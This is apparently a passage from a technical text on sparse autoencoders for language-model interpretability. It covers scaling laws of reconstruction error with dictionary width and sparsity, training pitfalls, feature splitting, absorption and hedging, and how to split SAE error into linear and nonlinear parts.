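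## Varying dictionary size and sparsity to find the limits of reconstruction

When a probe finds a concept in the activations but no latent matches it, the SAE may be too small or too sparse. Researchers can test this by training many SAEs on the same activations while changing only the width $n$ and the sparsity $k$. This sweep can separate the two models described earlier. Their best two-latent SAEs had the same error, although only one of the models had a concept that no latent matched.

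### How a sweep works

Researchers choose several widths, usually spaced by a constant factor, and several values of $k$. They train an SAE for each combination, measure its FVU on held-out activations, and plot FVU against width on log-log axes, with one line for each $k$. A straight falling line means that every doubling of the width removes the same fraction of the error. If the line flattens, part of the error is not shrinking with width. If it rises, training has gone wrong, because a wider dictionary could match the narrower one by leaving its extra vectors unused.

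Sparsity is informative only over a limited range. As $k$ approaches the number of dimensions $d$, reconstruction becomes trivial, because any $d$ independent directions can rebuild every activation if the code may use all of them with either sign. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports this in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. At $k = 512$, many SAE latents were active on a large share of inputs, and width mattered much less.

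### The scaling law

The standard description of these curves comes from the same work, which OpenAI researchers first released in 2024. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from five sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 series, continuing until the loss stopped improving. For small $k$, the FVU followed

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

with

$$A(k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

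In the usual reading, the first term is error due to limited capacity, which more latents would remove, and $B$ is structure that the SAE cannot express. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, the law gives these values:

| $k$ | $\alpha$ | First term | $B$ | Total FVU | Extra width needed to halve the first term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 71 times |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 23 times |

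About half of the error is in $B$ at either sparsity. Adding latents also helps more when more of them can be active at once.

$B$ is the level that a fitted curve approaches as the width grows, so we call it the fitted floor. It differs from the floor defined earlier, which was the error of the best possible dictionary at one width. Another difference is that the curve is fitted to the total error of trained SAEs, which includes any error from imperfect dictionaries and SAE encoders.

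### Why two widths cannot identify a fitted floor

Suppose that three SAEs with the same $k$ have the following losses.

| Width | Loss | Loss minus 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 64k | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 256k | 0.15 | 0.05 |

After subtracting 0.10, the loss halves each time the width quadruples. The data therefore fit a floor of 0.10 with an exponent of 0.5.

A researcher who had only the first two SAEs could fit their losses just as well with a power law that has no floor. The loss falls by a third when the width quadruples, which gives an exponent of 0.29 and a predicted loss of 0.133 at 256k. Any floor from zero to just below 0.20 fits the two points perfectly, so a researcher can't tell from the slope between them whether improvement is slow or fast but about to stop.

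With three widths spaced by a constant factor, the fitted floor has an exact formula:

$$B = \frac{L_1 L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1 + L_3 - 2L_2}$$

But small errors in the losses can change the estimated floor considerably. If the third loss were 0.14 instead of 0.15, the floor would drop from 0.10 to 0.05. Three points also can't test the law, because it has three unknowns at fixed $k$ and can fit any three losses that fall by shrinking amounts. A fourth width would test it. At 1,024k, the law with a floor of 0.10 predicts a loss of 0.125.

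### *The Geometric Wall*

Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single relative depth. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to all 68 layers across two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 844 JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. They hypothesized that activations lie near a manifold, a smooth surface that may have many dimensions, and that the shape of this surface determines how well an SAE can reconstruct the activations.

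They estimated four properties of each layer's activations:

- Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface locally. The estimate uses the distances from each activation to its two nearest neighbours.
- Curvature is the extra share of local variance that a flat patch fails to capture when the neighbourhood grows from 30 to 200 activations.
- Tangent variation is the amount by which the best-fitting flat patch rotates between nearby activations.
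- Heterogeneity is the variation in intrinsic dimension within a neighbourhood.

Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, 16k and 65k in the smaller model and 16k and 128k in the larger one. For those layers, the researchers therefore had to fit the law without a floor. They then tested whether the four properties could predict the resulting exponent at $k = 50$.

Curvature was the best single predictor, explaining 98% of the variance between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. More curved layers had lower exponents. Curvature and tangent variation are almost perfectly correlated across layers ($r = 0.98$), so we can't use this result to distinguish between them.

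Geometry changes gradually with depth, so a layer's position might predict the exponent as well as its geometry does. To check this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of consecutive layers, dropped the layers next to each block from the training data, and predicted the exponents inside the block. The table gives $R^2$ values, where a negative value means the predictions were worse than predicting the average.

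| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held out | 9B, all layers | 9B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Cubic spline of depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Geometry clearly predicts the exponents better than depth does on held-out layers, but the comparison favors geometry. Polynomials and splines in depth extrapolate badly, whereas the geometric predictors use measurements from the held-out layers themselves. After the researchers removed a smooth function of depth from the exponents, geometry could not predict what remained. Geometry therefore predicts the broad profile across layers, but there is no evidence that it explains the small departures from it.

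The exponents have the same weakness as the two-width example. Three layers in each model have SAEs of more widths, so the researchers could fit floors there. In the 2B model, the exponents fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased. With a floor, all three were between 0.38 and 0.40, so the floor accounted for the apparent drop in the rate of improvement.

Within each model, the layers rank in the same order by fitted floor, curvature and intrinsic dimension. This is weak evidence, because a random order of three layers would match one time in six. The comparison also can't separate curvature from intrinsic dimension, since both rank the layers identically. Before fitting, the researchers dropped points where a wider SAE had a higher loss or where improvement sped up with width. A curve with a floor can't show either pattern, so this filtering favours the floor,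 although 91% of the points remained.

#### The synthetic manifolds

To separate dimension from curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each began as a flat region with 4 to 16 dimensions. They bent all but 13 of them by adding random cosine waves, choosing the strength of the bending independently of the dimension. They then trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ at five widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule throughout.

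The main analysis covered the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. With fewer dimensions, 32 active latents can span both the flat directions and the main directions in which the surface bends.

| Share of variance explained by | Rate of improvement with width | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature alone | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

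Dimension therefore mostly determined how fast SAEs improved with width, and curvature mostly determined the error that remained at the largest width. On the flat manifolds, almost no error remained (less than 0.002% of the squared length), as expected, because a flat region with 16 dimensions needs only 32 latents, one for each direction and its opposite, with at most 16 active at a time.

This experiment is the best evidence that curvature can produce error that shrinks only slowly as the dictionary gets wider. It doesn't show how much of the error in Gemma comes from curvature, since real activations may also contain noise, dense structure and concepts that the SAEs missed.

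### Whether the fitted floor is a real limit

Zaher and colleagues describe $B$ as "variance no dictionary can capture" at a given sparsity. Taken literally, this is wrong even if only one latent may be active. If a dictionary vector of length 1 points at an angle $\theta$ to the activation $x$, the best reconstruction along it leaves a squared error of

$$\|x\|^2 \sin^2\theta.$$

With enough dictionary vectors, every possible activation has one pointing in almost the same direction, so the error can be as small as desired. An ordinary TopK encoder can find it, because that vector has the largest inner product with $x$. Gao and colleagues make the same point, and add that such an SAE would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Because the error can be made this small, they had not expected to need a floor in their law, but including one made the fits substantially better.

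Curvature does not change this conclusion. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and covered by $n$ equally spaced latents, with one active at a time. The average squared error is about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$ of the squared length, which is 5% for 8 latents and 1.3% for 16, and it approaches zero as $n$ grows.

*The Geometric Wall* argues in an appendix that curvature leaves some error even with unlimited latents whenever $k < m + m(m+1)/2$, where $m$ is the intrinsic dimension. The circle is a counterexample because it meets this condition, with $m = 1$ and $k = 1$, yet the error vanishes. The error from curvature increases with the squared distance between an activation and the dictionary vectors near it, and this distance shrinks as the dictionary grows. Elsewhere in the paper, Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the wall would persist at infinite width.

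In practice, no SAE comes close to covering every direction. With one active latent in 768 dimensions, it would take more than $10^{383}$ latents to keep the error below 10% for every possible activation. The rate at which the error falls is therefore what matters in a real sweep, and the error from some components falls so slowly that it looks constant. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise and found a scaling exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. For the noise, halving the error would take 34 million times as many latents. They suggest that activations may contain a range of components, from highly structured to almost pure noise.

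The three losses in the earlier example show how hard it is to distinguish a slow decline from a floor. A sum of two declining terms, with no floor, also fits them exactly:

$$L = 0.175\left(\frac{n}{16\text{k}}\right)^{-0.55} + 0.125\left(\frac{n}{16\text{k}}\right)^{-0.04}$$

At 1,024k latents, this formula predicts a loss of 0.124, and the law with a floor predicts 0.125. Noise between training runs could easily hide the difference. Zaher and colleagues compared the law with three alternatives, including a sum of this kind, and the law scored best on a standard criterion at five of the six layers. But the criterion penalises extra parameters, so a constant will score better whenever a slow decline can't be detected in the data.

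$B$ is therefore best treated as error that barely changes with width over the range tested. It may come from noise or curvature, but a long tail of rare concepts that the SAE misses could produce an equally flat curve. Suppose the $i$-th largest concept contributes variance proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and an SAE with $n$ latents captures the largest $n$. The variance it misses is then roughly proportional to $n^{-a}$. If $a$ is 0.04, the curve is as flat as the one for noise, even though all the missing variance comes from separate concepts, each with its own direction.

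### Training problems that change the curve

The law also assumes that all SAEs in the sweep are about equally well trained. Wide SAEs are harder to train, so their losses are often too high, which flattens the curve for reasons unrelated to the model being studied.

#### Too little training

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows with its number of latents $n$, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. They couldn't train their 16-million-latent SAE for that long, so they left it out of the scaling series.

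Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) provide data on the size of the effect in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained SAEs of four widths on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with three token budgets, keeping an average of 32 latents active. The table gives the lowest FVU they reached at each width. The fitted floor comes from applying the three-width formula to the first three losses.

| Training tokens | 16k | 32k | 64k | Fitted floor | 128k |
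|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.335 | 0.33 | 0.327 |
| 640 million | 0.348 | 0.320 | 0.301 | 0.26 | 0.289 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.347 | 0.319 | 0.297 | 0.22 | 0.280 |

The studied model, layer and sparsity are the same in every row, but the fitted floor falls by a third as training gets longer. In the first row, the 128k SAE has a lower loss than the fitted floor. The floor in the last row is still uncertain, because each loss comes from a single training run. Changing the 32k loss by 0.001 in either direction would move that floor to about 0.17 or 0.24.

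One solution is to include the amount of training data in the law. Koriagin and colleagues fitted such a law to 96 runs and estimated that an FVU of 0.24 would remain with unlimited width and data. A version fitted to only the three smaller widths predicted the 128k SAE well at the largest budget but less accurately at smaller budgets.

Repeating the same activations can be less useful than adding new ones. With 128 million training tokens but only 1 million distinct activations, going from 16k to 64k latents reduced the FVU by 0.006. When all 128 million activations were distinct, the same change reduced it by 0.026. At the largest budget, each doubling of the width roughly doubled the number of distinct activations needed for near-best results.

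This problem also affects the Gemma Scope results. SAEs with up to 16k latents had 4 billion training tokens, those with 32k to 524k had 8 billion, and those with 1 million had 16 billion. Zaher and colleagues calculate that the largest SAEs would have needed about 60 billion tokens to be as well trained as the smallest, if the GPT-4 rule applies. By the same rule, the 128k SAEs had about half the tokens they needed. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the 128k SAE had a higher loss than the 16k one at $k = 50$.

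Zaher and colleagues accept that the sizes of their exponents depend on this training schedule, but argue that their main result does not, because it concerns only whether geometry predicts the exponents. However, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on earlier layers of GPT-2 small need noticeably more tokens to converge. If the same is true of Gemma, a schedule that depends only on width would flatten the curves of some layers more than others, which could change how well geometry predicts the exponents. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem because its SAEs trained until they stopped improving or reached a common step limit.

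#### Dead latents

A latent that never activates adds to the nominal width but not to the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of dead latents rose from about 2% in an SAE with 1 million latents to 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million. The largest SAE was nominally 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. If the error depends on live latents with an exponent of 0.5, a plot against nominal width would give an exponent of about 0.35. Plotting the loss against the number of live latents corrects for this, though some "dead" latents may represent concepts too rare to appear in the 10 million test tokens.

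#### Learning rates

The best training settings also change with width. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges scales as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so it is four times smaller at 256k latents than at 16k. A single rate for all widths may therefore be too high for the widest SAE, or so low that the narrowest is undertrained if the number of steps is limited. Templeton and colleagues used one learning rate for their scaling sweep. They later found that the best rate fell as the compute budget grew and chose the rates for their larger runs accordingly.

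Many sweeps vary dictionary size and keep the other settings fixed. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) uses the same training hyperparameters and sparsity settings at every size, so that differences can be attributed mainly to dictionary size. But if the best settings differ by size, this approach mixes the effect of size with the effect of poor tuning.

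The same doubt applies to *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which varied sparsity widely and tried SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Every SAE had the same learning rate and three passes over 1.2 million images, with one activation per image. On activations from the image model DINOv2, reconstruction improved similarly at all three widths as the sparsity penalty weakened. The extra latents may have been of little use, or 3.6 million training examples may have been too few for the wider SAEs to learn to use them.

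#### Unequal sparsity

In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, researchers set the strength of the sparsity penalty, and L0 results from training. The same penalty can therefore produce a different L0 at each width, and L0 strongly affects the loss. According to the GPT-4 law, raising $k$ from 32 to 100 in an SAE with 131,072 latents reduces the error as much as making it 11 times wider. At a fixed width of 32k, Koriagin and colleagues saw a large gap in FVU between an SAE that kept 32 latents active (0.32) and a JumpReLU SAE that settled at about 100 (0.24). TopK avoids the problem by fixing $k$ directly. For other designs, researchers can train SAEs with several penalties and interpolate to a common L0, as Zaher and colleagues did.

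Even at matched L0, the SAE with the lowest loss may not have the best latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial activations from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present in each. They trained one SAE with an L0 of 5 and built another from the true concept directions with the same L0. The trained SAE had a lower squared error (2.73 versus 4.88) because it mixed correlated concepts. They also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the true directions even if it starts with them.

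Selecting SAEs by reconstruction error alone would therefore reject the correct dictionary in this range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose guiding the choice of $k$ instead by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors, which rises when the same concepts are mixed into several latents. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 their method chose matched the one at which small groups of latents were most useful for classification.

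## Following one concept as dictionary size and sparsity change

The SAEs from a sweep can also show what happens to one concept. If a 16k SAE has no latent for the concept but a 64k SAE does, the smaller SAE may have missed the concept or expressed the same information through other latents. A concept can even have a latent at 16k but not at 64k, although the reconstruction improves. The fitted floor can't distinguish these cases because it describes only the total error.

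### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that turns into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, none of which matches punctuation as a whole. If $m$ latents split a concept's examples equally and never activate on anything else, together they detect the concept perfectly. But each alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/m$, so its $F_1$ score is $2/(m+1)$, or 0.5 for three latents.

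In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops activating on cases that have their own latents, as the latent for words starting with S did on *short*. As more cases get their own latents, the general concept increasingly appears to be missing, although the reconstruction still contains it.

Composed latents stand for combinations of independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and it represents a blue square with two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. This larger SAE has no single latent for "blue", although its three blue latents together identify the colour.

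All three arrangements can reduce the number of active latents without losing information, so a sparsity penalty favours them.

### Moving latents between SAEs

To find out what a wider SAE adds, Leask and colleagues inserted its latents into a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error, a method they call SAE stitching. If the narrower SAE has an error of $e$ on some input, and the inserted latent adds $g\,v$ to the reconstruction, where $v$ has length 1, the squared error changes by

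$$g^2 - 2g\,(v \cdot e).$$

Adding a latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one reduces the reconstruction error only if that error already contained more than half of what the latent adds. A latent that repeats information from the narrower SAE increases the error, because the reconstruction then includes that information twice.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, so the researchers sorted them by cosine similarity. In GPT-2 small, they called a latent in the wider SAE "novel" if its dictionary vector had a similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the narrower SAE. They treated the others as new versions of existing latents and swapped them in for their counterparts. Exploratory tests suggested a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

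These thresholds can misclassify composed latents. An equal mix of two perpendicular vectors has a similarity of 0.71 with each, but a mix of three has only 0.58. The mix of three would count as novel under the GPT-2 threshold even if the narrower SAE had all its parts. Inserting that latent and measuring the error would reveal the mistake.

In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel, meaning they had no match in an SAE with 768. Random variation between training runs explains little of this, since 94% of latents had a match when two SAEs were equally wide. Adding the novel latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The wider SAE's error was 18% lower than the narrower one's, so roughly half of the improvement came from information that the narrower SAE had lost, and the rest presumably came from better versions of existing latents. Width may not be the only cause, because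 both SAEs had the same sparsity penalty and the wider one had more active latents (39.5 on average, compared with 35.2).

One of the novel latents activates on the phrase "make sure". The vectors nearest to it in the narrower SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs that activate this latent, the narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's was 0.29 higher. The narrower SAE evidently loses something on these inputs, but it may still have latents for "make" and "sure" that together identify the phrase. A probe for "make sure" on the narrower SAE's reconstruction would show whether the phrase can still be identified.

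### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the dictionary vectors of another SAE instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 vectors in a GPT-2 SAE. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

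The parts closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar width. A latent that first appears in a wide SAE may therefore consist largely of concepts that a narrower SAE already had. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The studied model itself may also place Einstein's direction close to "scientist", in which case the parts would reflect the model's geometry rather than a side effect of the sparsity penalty.

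### Probing results by width

Leask and colleagues used single-latent probes to test how well SAEs of different widths capture concepts in eight datasets, including review sentiment and the language of a text. They describe the relationship between width and accuracy as "complex and dataset dependent". If wider SAEs mainly added missing concepts, the best latent's accuracy should keep rising with width.

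They also zeroed the latents most relevant to one concept, up to 50 at a time, and checked whether this harmed only the probe for that concept. Scores on this test tended to fall as dictionary size increased. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, likewise found that larger dictionaries generally improve reconstruction but can make concepts harder to isolate.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE width made almost no difference to their probes on Gemma-2-9B, though narrower SAEs did very slightly better. A higher L0 seemed to help. On most datasets, scores rose smoothly as the probe used more latents, but on some they jumped at a particular number. One would expect a jump when a concept has split into a few large pieces, whereas a smooth rise suggests that many latents each carry a little of it.

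### Measuring absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, introduced the first test for absorption. They used the first letters of words because the correct answer is always known. For each letter, the test works as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. If a $k$-sparse probe's $F_1$ score rises by more than 0.03 when it gains another latent, treat that latent as part of a split.
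2. Find words that a linear probe on the activations classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents activates.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much zeroing each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent leads the runner-up by at least 1.0 on this measure and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

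The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly.

The latent for the word *short* had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. After the researchers removed that direction from the *short* latent's dictionary vector, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

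Every SAE tested showed absorption. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, it was more common at 65k latents than at 16k and became more common as L0 fell. The test probably underestimates these rates, because it ignores words where the main latents activate weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the letter information has moved to another token by then.

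Newer absorption metrics measure directions instead of effects on the model. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses one on first letters and other families of concepts. It counts full absorption when the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. That latent must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe, which is a weak requirement on its own because about a quarter of random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would meet it. A second score covers partial absorption, where the main latents supply too little of the component and other latents make up the difference.

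*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also links absorption to sparsity, concluding from SAEBench results that SAEs with a low L0 have high absorption scores. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, have much less absorption. However, Martin-Linares and Ling note that these SAEs still contain redundant and composed latents.

#### When the specific concept disappears

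Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the opposite effect, in which several specific concepts lose their latents to one general latent. Suppose each specific concept adds $v + \alpha r_i$ to the activation, where $v$ is a shared direction and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to it and to one another. All these vectors have length 1. If $k$ of the concepts are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single latent for $v$ costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

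$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 1 for two concepts and 0.625 for five. If only one concept is present at a time, the shared latent doesn't give a lower loss at any penalty. So a specific concept that often occurs with related concepts may gain its own latent when the penalty weakens, even if the dictionary width stays the same.

On artificial data, trained TopK SAEs switched within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries mixed general and specific latents, a case the formula doesn't cover. The formula also doesn't account for the number of latents available. A narrow SAE may have to use the shared latent even when the penalty is weak.

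### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but narrow SAEs have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has no latent for a concept, the latents for correlated concepts take on part of that concept's direction. This reduces reconstruction error, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't necessarily prevent it.

The simplest example has two perpendicular concepts and an SAE with one latent. Concept 1 is present on 25% of inputs, and concept 2 is present on a fifth of those inputs and no others. If the SAE uses the same vector to encode and decode, and has no biases, the best vector is proportional to $w_1 + 0.24\,w_2$. The trained SAE's latent had nearly the same proportions. When two concepts tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other.

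Hedging can let a probe detect a concept from the reconstruction even when the concept has no latent of its own. In this example, the best latent has a value of 0.97 when concept 1 occurs alone and 1.20 when concepts 1 and 2 occur together. The probe could use this difference to detect concept 2 perfectly. If the strength of concept 1 varied much, the latent's values in the two cases would overlap and the probe would make mistakes.

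To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to an existing SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. They checked how far the old dictionary vectors had moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe at 4,096 latents and below, but some remained at 65,536. A single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent links to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

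Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their first group of latents is in effect a narrow SAE. Giving the smaller groups less weight in training improved several scores, but neither problem disappeared.

### The effect of a wrong L0

An SAE can mix concepts if it is allowed too few active latents at once, even when it has enough latents in total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a small example with two perpendicular concepts of strength 1 and an SAE with two latents that can use only one at a time. Concept 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both concepts occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The table compares their two dictionaries with a third, composed one.

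| Dictionary vectors, before scaling to length 1 | Error, concept 1 alone | Error, both concepts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| $0.6w_1 + 0.4w_2$ and $w_2$ | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary has the highest error, and the composed one has none. A low L0 can therefore produce composed latents even without an explicit sparsity penalty.

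The mixing follows the correlations in the data. In a test with five concepts, two of them active on average, an SAE started with the correct dictionary but had its L0 limited to 1.8. Four latents took on a share of the fifth concept, with the same sign as its correlation with their own concepts. In a larger test, setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high left many correct.

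The L0 used at the start of training can also have a lasting effect. When the researchers started with an L0 that was too high and lowered it to the correct value, the SAE learned the right concepts, but when they started too low and raised it, many latents stayed wrong.

The right L0 also depends on width. In the previous section's artificial data with 50 concepts, an SAE with only 25 latents should ideally represent the 25 most frequent concepts. On average, 7.6 of those are active at once, compared with 11 of all 50, and SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the cleanest latents. An L0 that suits one width can therefore be harmful at another. Keeping L0 fixed across widths makes reconstruction errors comparable, but following a concept requires several values of L0 at each width.

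#### Choosing L0 for one concept

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average similarity between dictionary vectors as a guide to choosing L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this method gives an L0 of around 200 to 250, whereas most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. They caution that similarity can stay near its minimum across a wide range of L0 values, so the method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum. It needs no labels, which makes it useful for models in fields such as biology, but they recommend adding probing tests where labels exist.

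Other tests favour lower values. SAEBench recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across tasks. In *A is for Absorption*, single latents detected first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. At lower L0, latents rarely activated on the wrong letter but missed many words, while at higher L0 they missed fewer words but activated on the wrong letter more often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same trade-off in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial data where they knew exactly which concepts were present, so wrong labels can't fully explain it.

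Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, since the probing results that peaked near an L0 of 200 used 16 latents at a time. There may also be no single correct L0. Some latents in Gemma-2-2B appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared more mixed. For one missing concept, trying a range of L0 values is safer than relying on an optimum for the whole SAE.

### What to record in a sweep

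At every combination of width and L0, researchers should record three scores on the same held-out inputs:

- The best single latent's $F_1$ score, along with its precision and recall.
- The best score from a few latents, for example 2, 4, 8 and 16.
- The score of a probe on the full reconstruction.

They should choose the latents on separate data and also record the probe's score on the original activations, as in the four-object test.

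The combined score of a few latents distinguishes splitting from absorption. For example, suppose a concept covers 100 equally common words. If it splits into two equal halves, the best single latent has an $F_1$ score of 0.67, and the two latents together score 1. If 50 of the words each get their own latent instead, the general latent also scores 0.67, but adding a second latent recovers only one more word and raises the score to 0.68, and perfect detection takes 51 latents. In both cases, a probe on the reconstruction can still detect the concept.

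| Explanation | Best single latent | Best few latents | Full reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations lack the concept | Near baseline at every setting | Near baseline | Near baseline |
| The narrower SAE dropped the concept | Low, then high at a larger width | Rises at the same width | Rises at the same width |
| Splitting | Falls as width grows | Stays high once the probe can use every piece | Stays high |
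| Absorption | Recall falls as width grows, while precision stays high | Improves slowly with each added latent | Stays high |
| Hedging or too low an L0 | Confuses the concept with correlated ones | Often improves at a higher L0 or larger width | Can be high even without a matching latent |

Concluding that the model lacks the concept also requires a low probe score on the activations, though a failed probe doesn't prove the concept is absent. If the probe scores high on the activations but low on the reconstructions at every dictionary size and sparsity level, the SAEs are losing the concept.

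Composed latents produce the same scores as splitting. To tell them apart, researchers can check whether each latent also identifies a second, independent concept, as a "blue square" latent identifies a shape as well as a color. For suspected absorption, they can examine the inputs that the general latent misses. A more specific latent should be active on each of these inputs, and its dictionary vector should contain enough of the concept's direction to replace the general latent's missing contribution.

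## Dividing the reconstruction error into linear and nonlinear parts

The probing tests need labels for a concept chosen in advance, and a sweep measures only the size of the error. Engels and colleagues looked for a way to tell, without labels, how much of an SAE's error consists of concepts it has not learned. Their method relies on the finding that a linear function of the activation can predict much of the error.

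### The method

If an SAE has no latent for some direction, whatever the activation contains along that direction ends up in the error, and a linear map can copy it from the activation. Other errors come from the SAE itself, for example when a latent activates at the wrong strength. The SAE is a nonlinear function of the activation, so a linear map should be worse at predicting these. Engels and colleagues therefore split the error in four steps:

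1. Run the SAE on many activations and compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ for each.
2. Use least squares to find the matrix $B$ and offset $c$ that bring $Bx + c$ as close as possible to $e$.
3. On held-out activations, call $Bx + c$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx - c$, the nonlinear error.
4. Add the linear error to the reconstruction and compute the fraction of variance that remains unexplained:

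$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x} - (Bx + c)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. They also fitted a separate regression that predicts only the squared length of the error.

The experiments covered 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). The researchers ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 and tested them on the rest. The activations have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so overfitting was not a serious risk.

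### How much of the error is linear

Engels and colleagues report that the regressions explained 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length across all models, layers and SAE settings, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first and last few layers. In most layers of Gemma 2 9B, the activation predicted the length of the error much better than the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's loss did. In the first few layers, the token's identity predicted it better.

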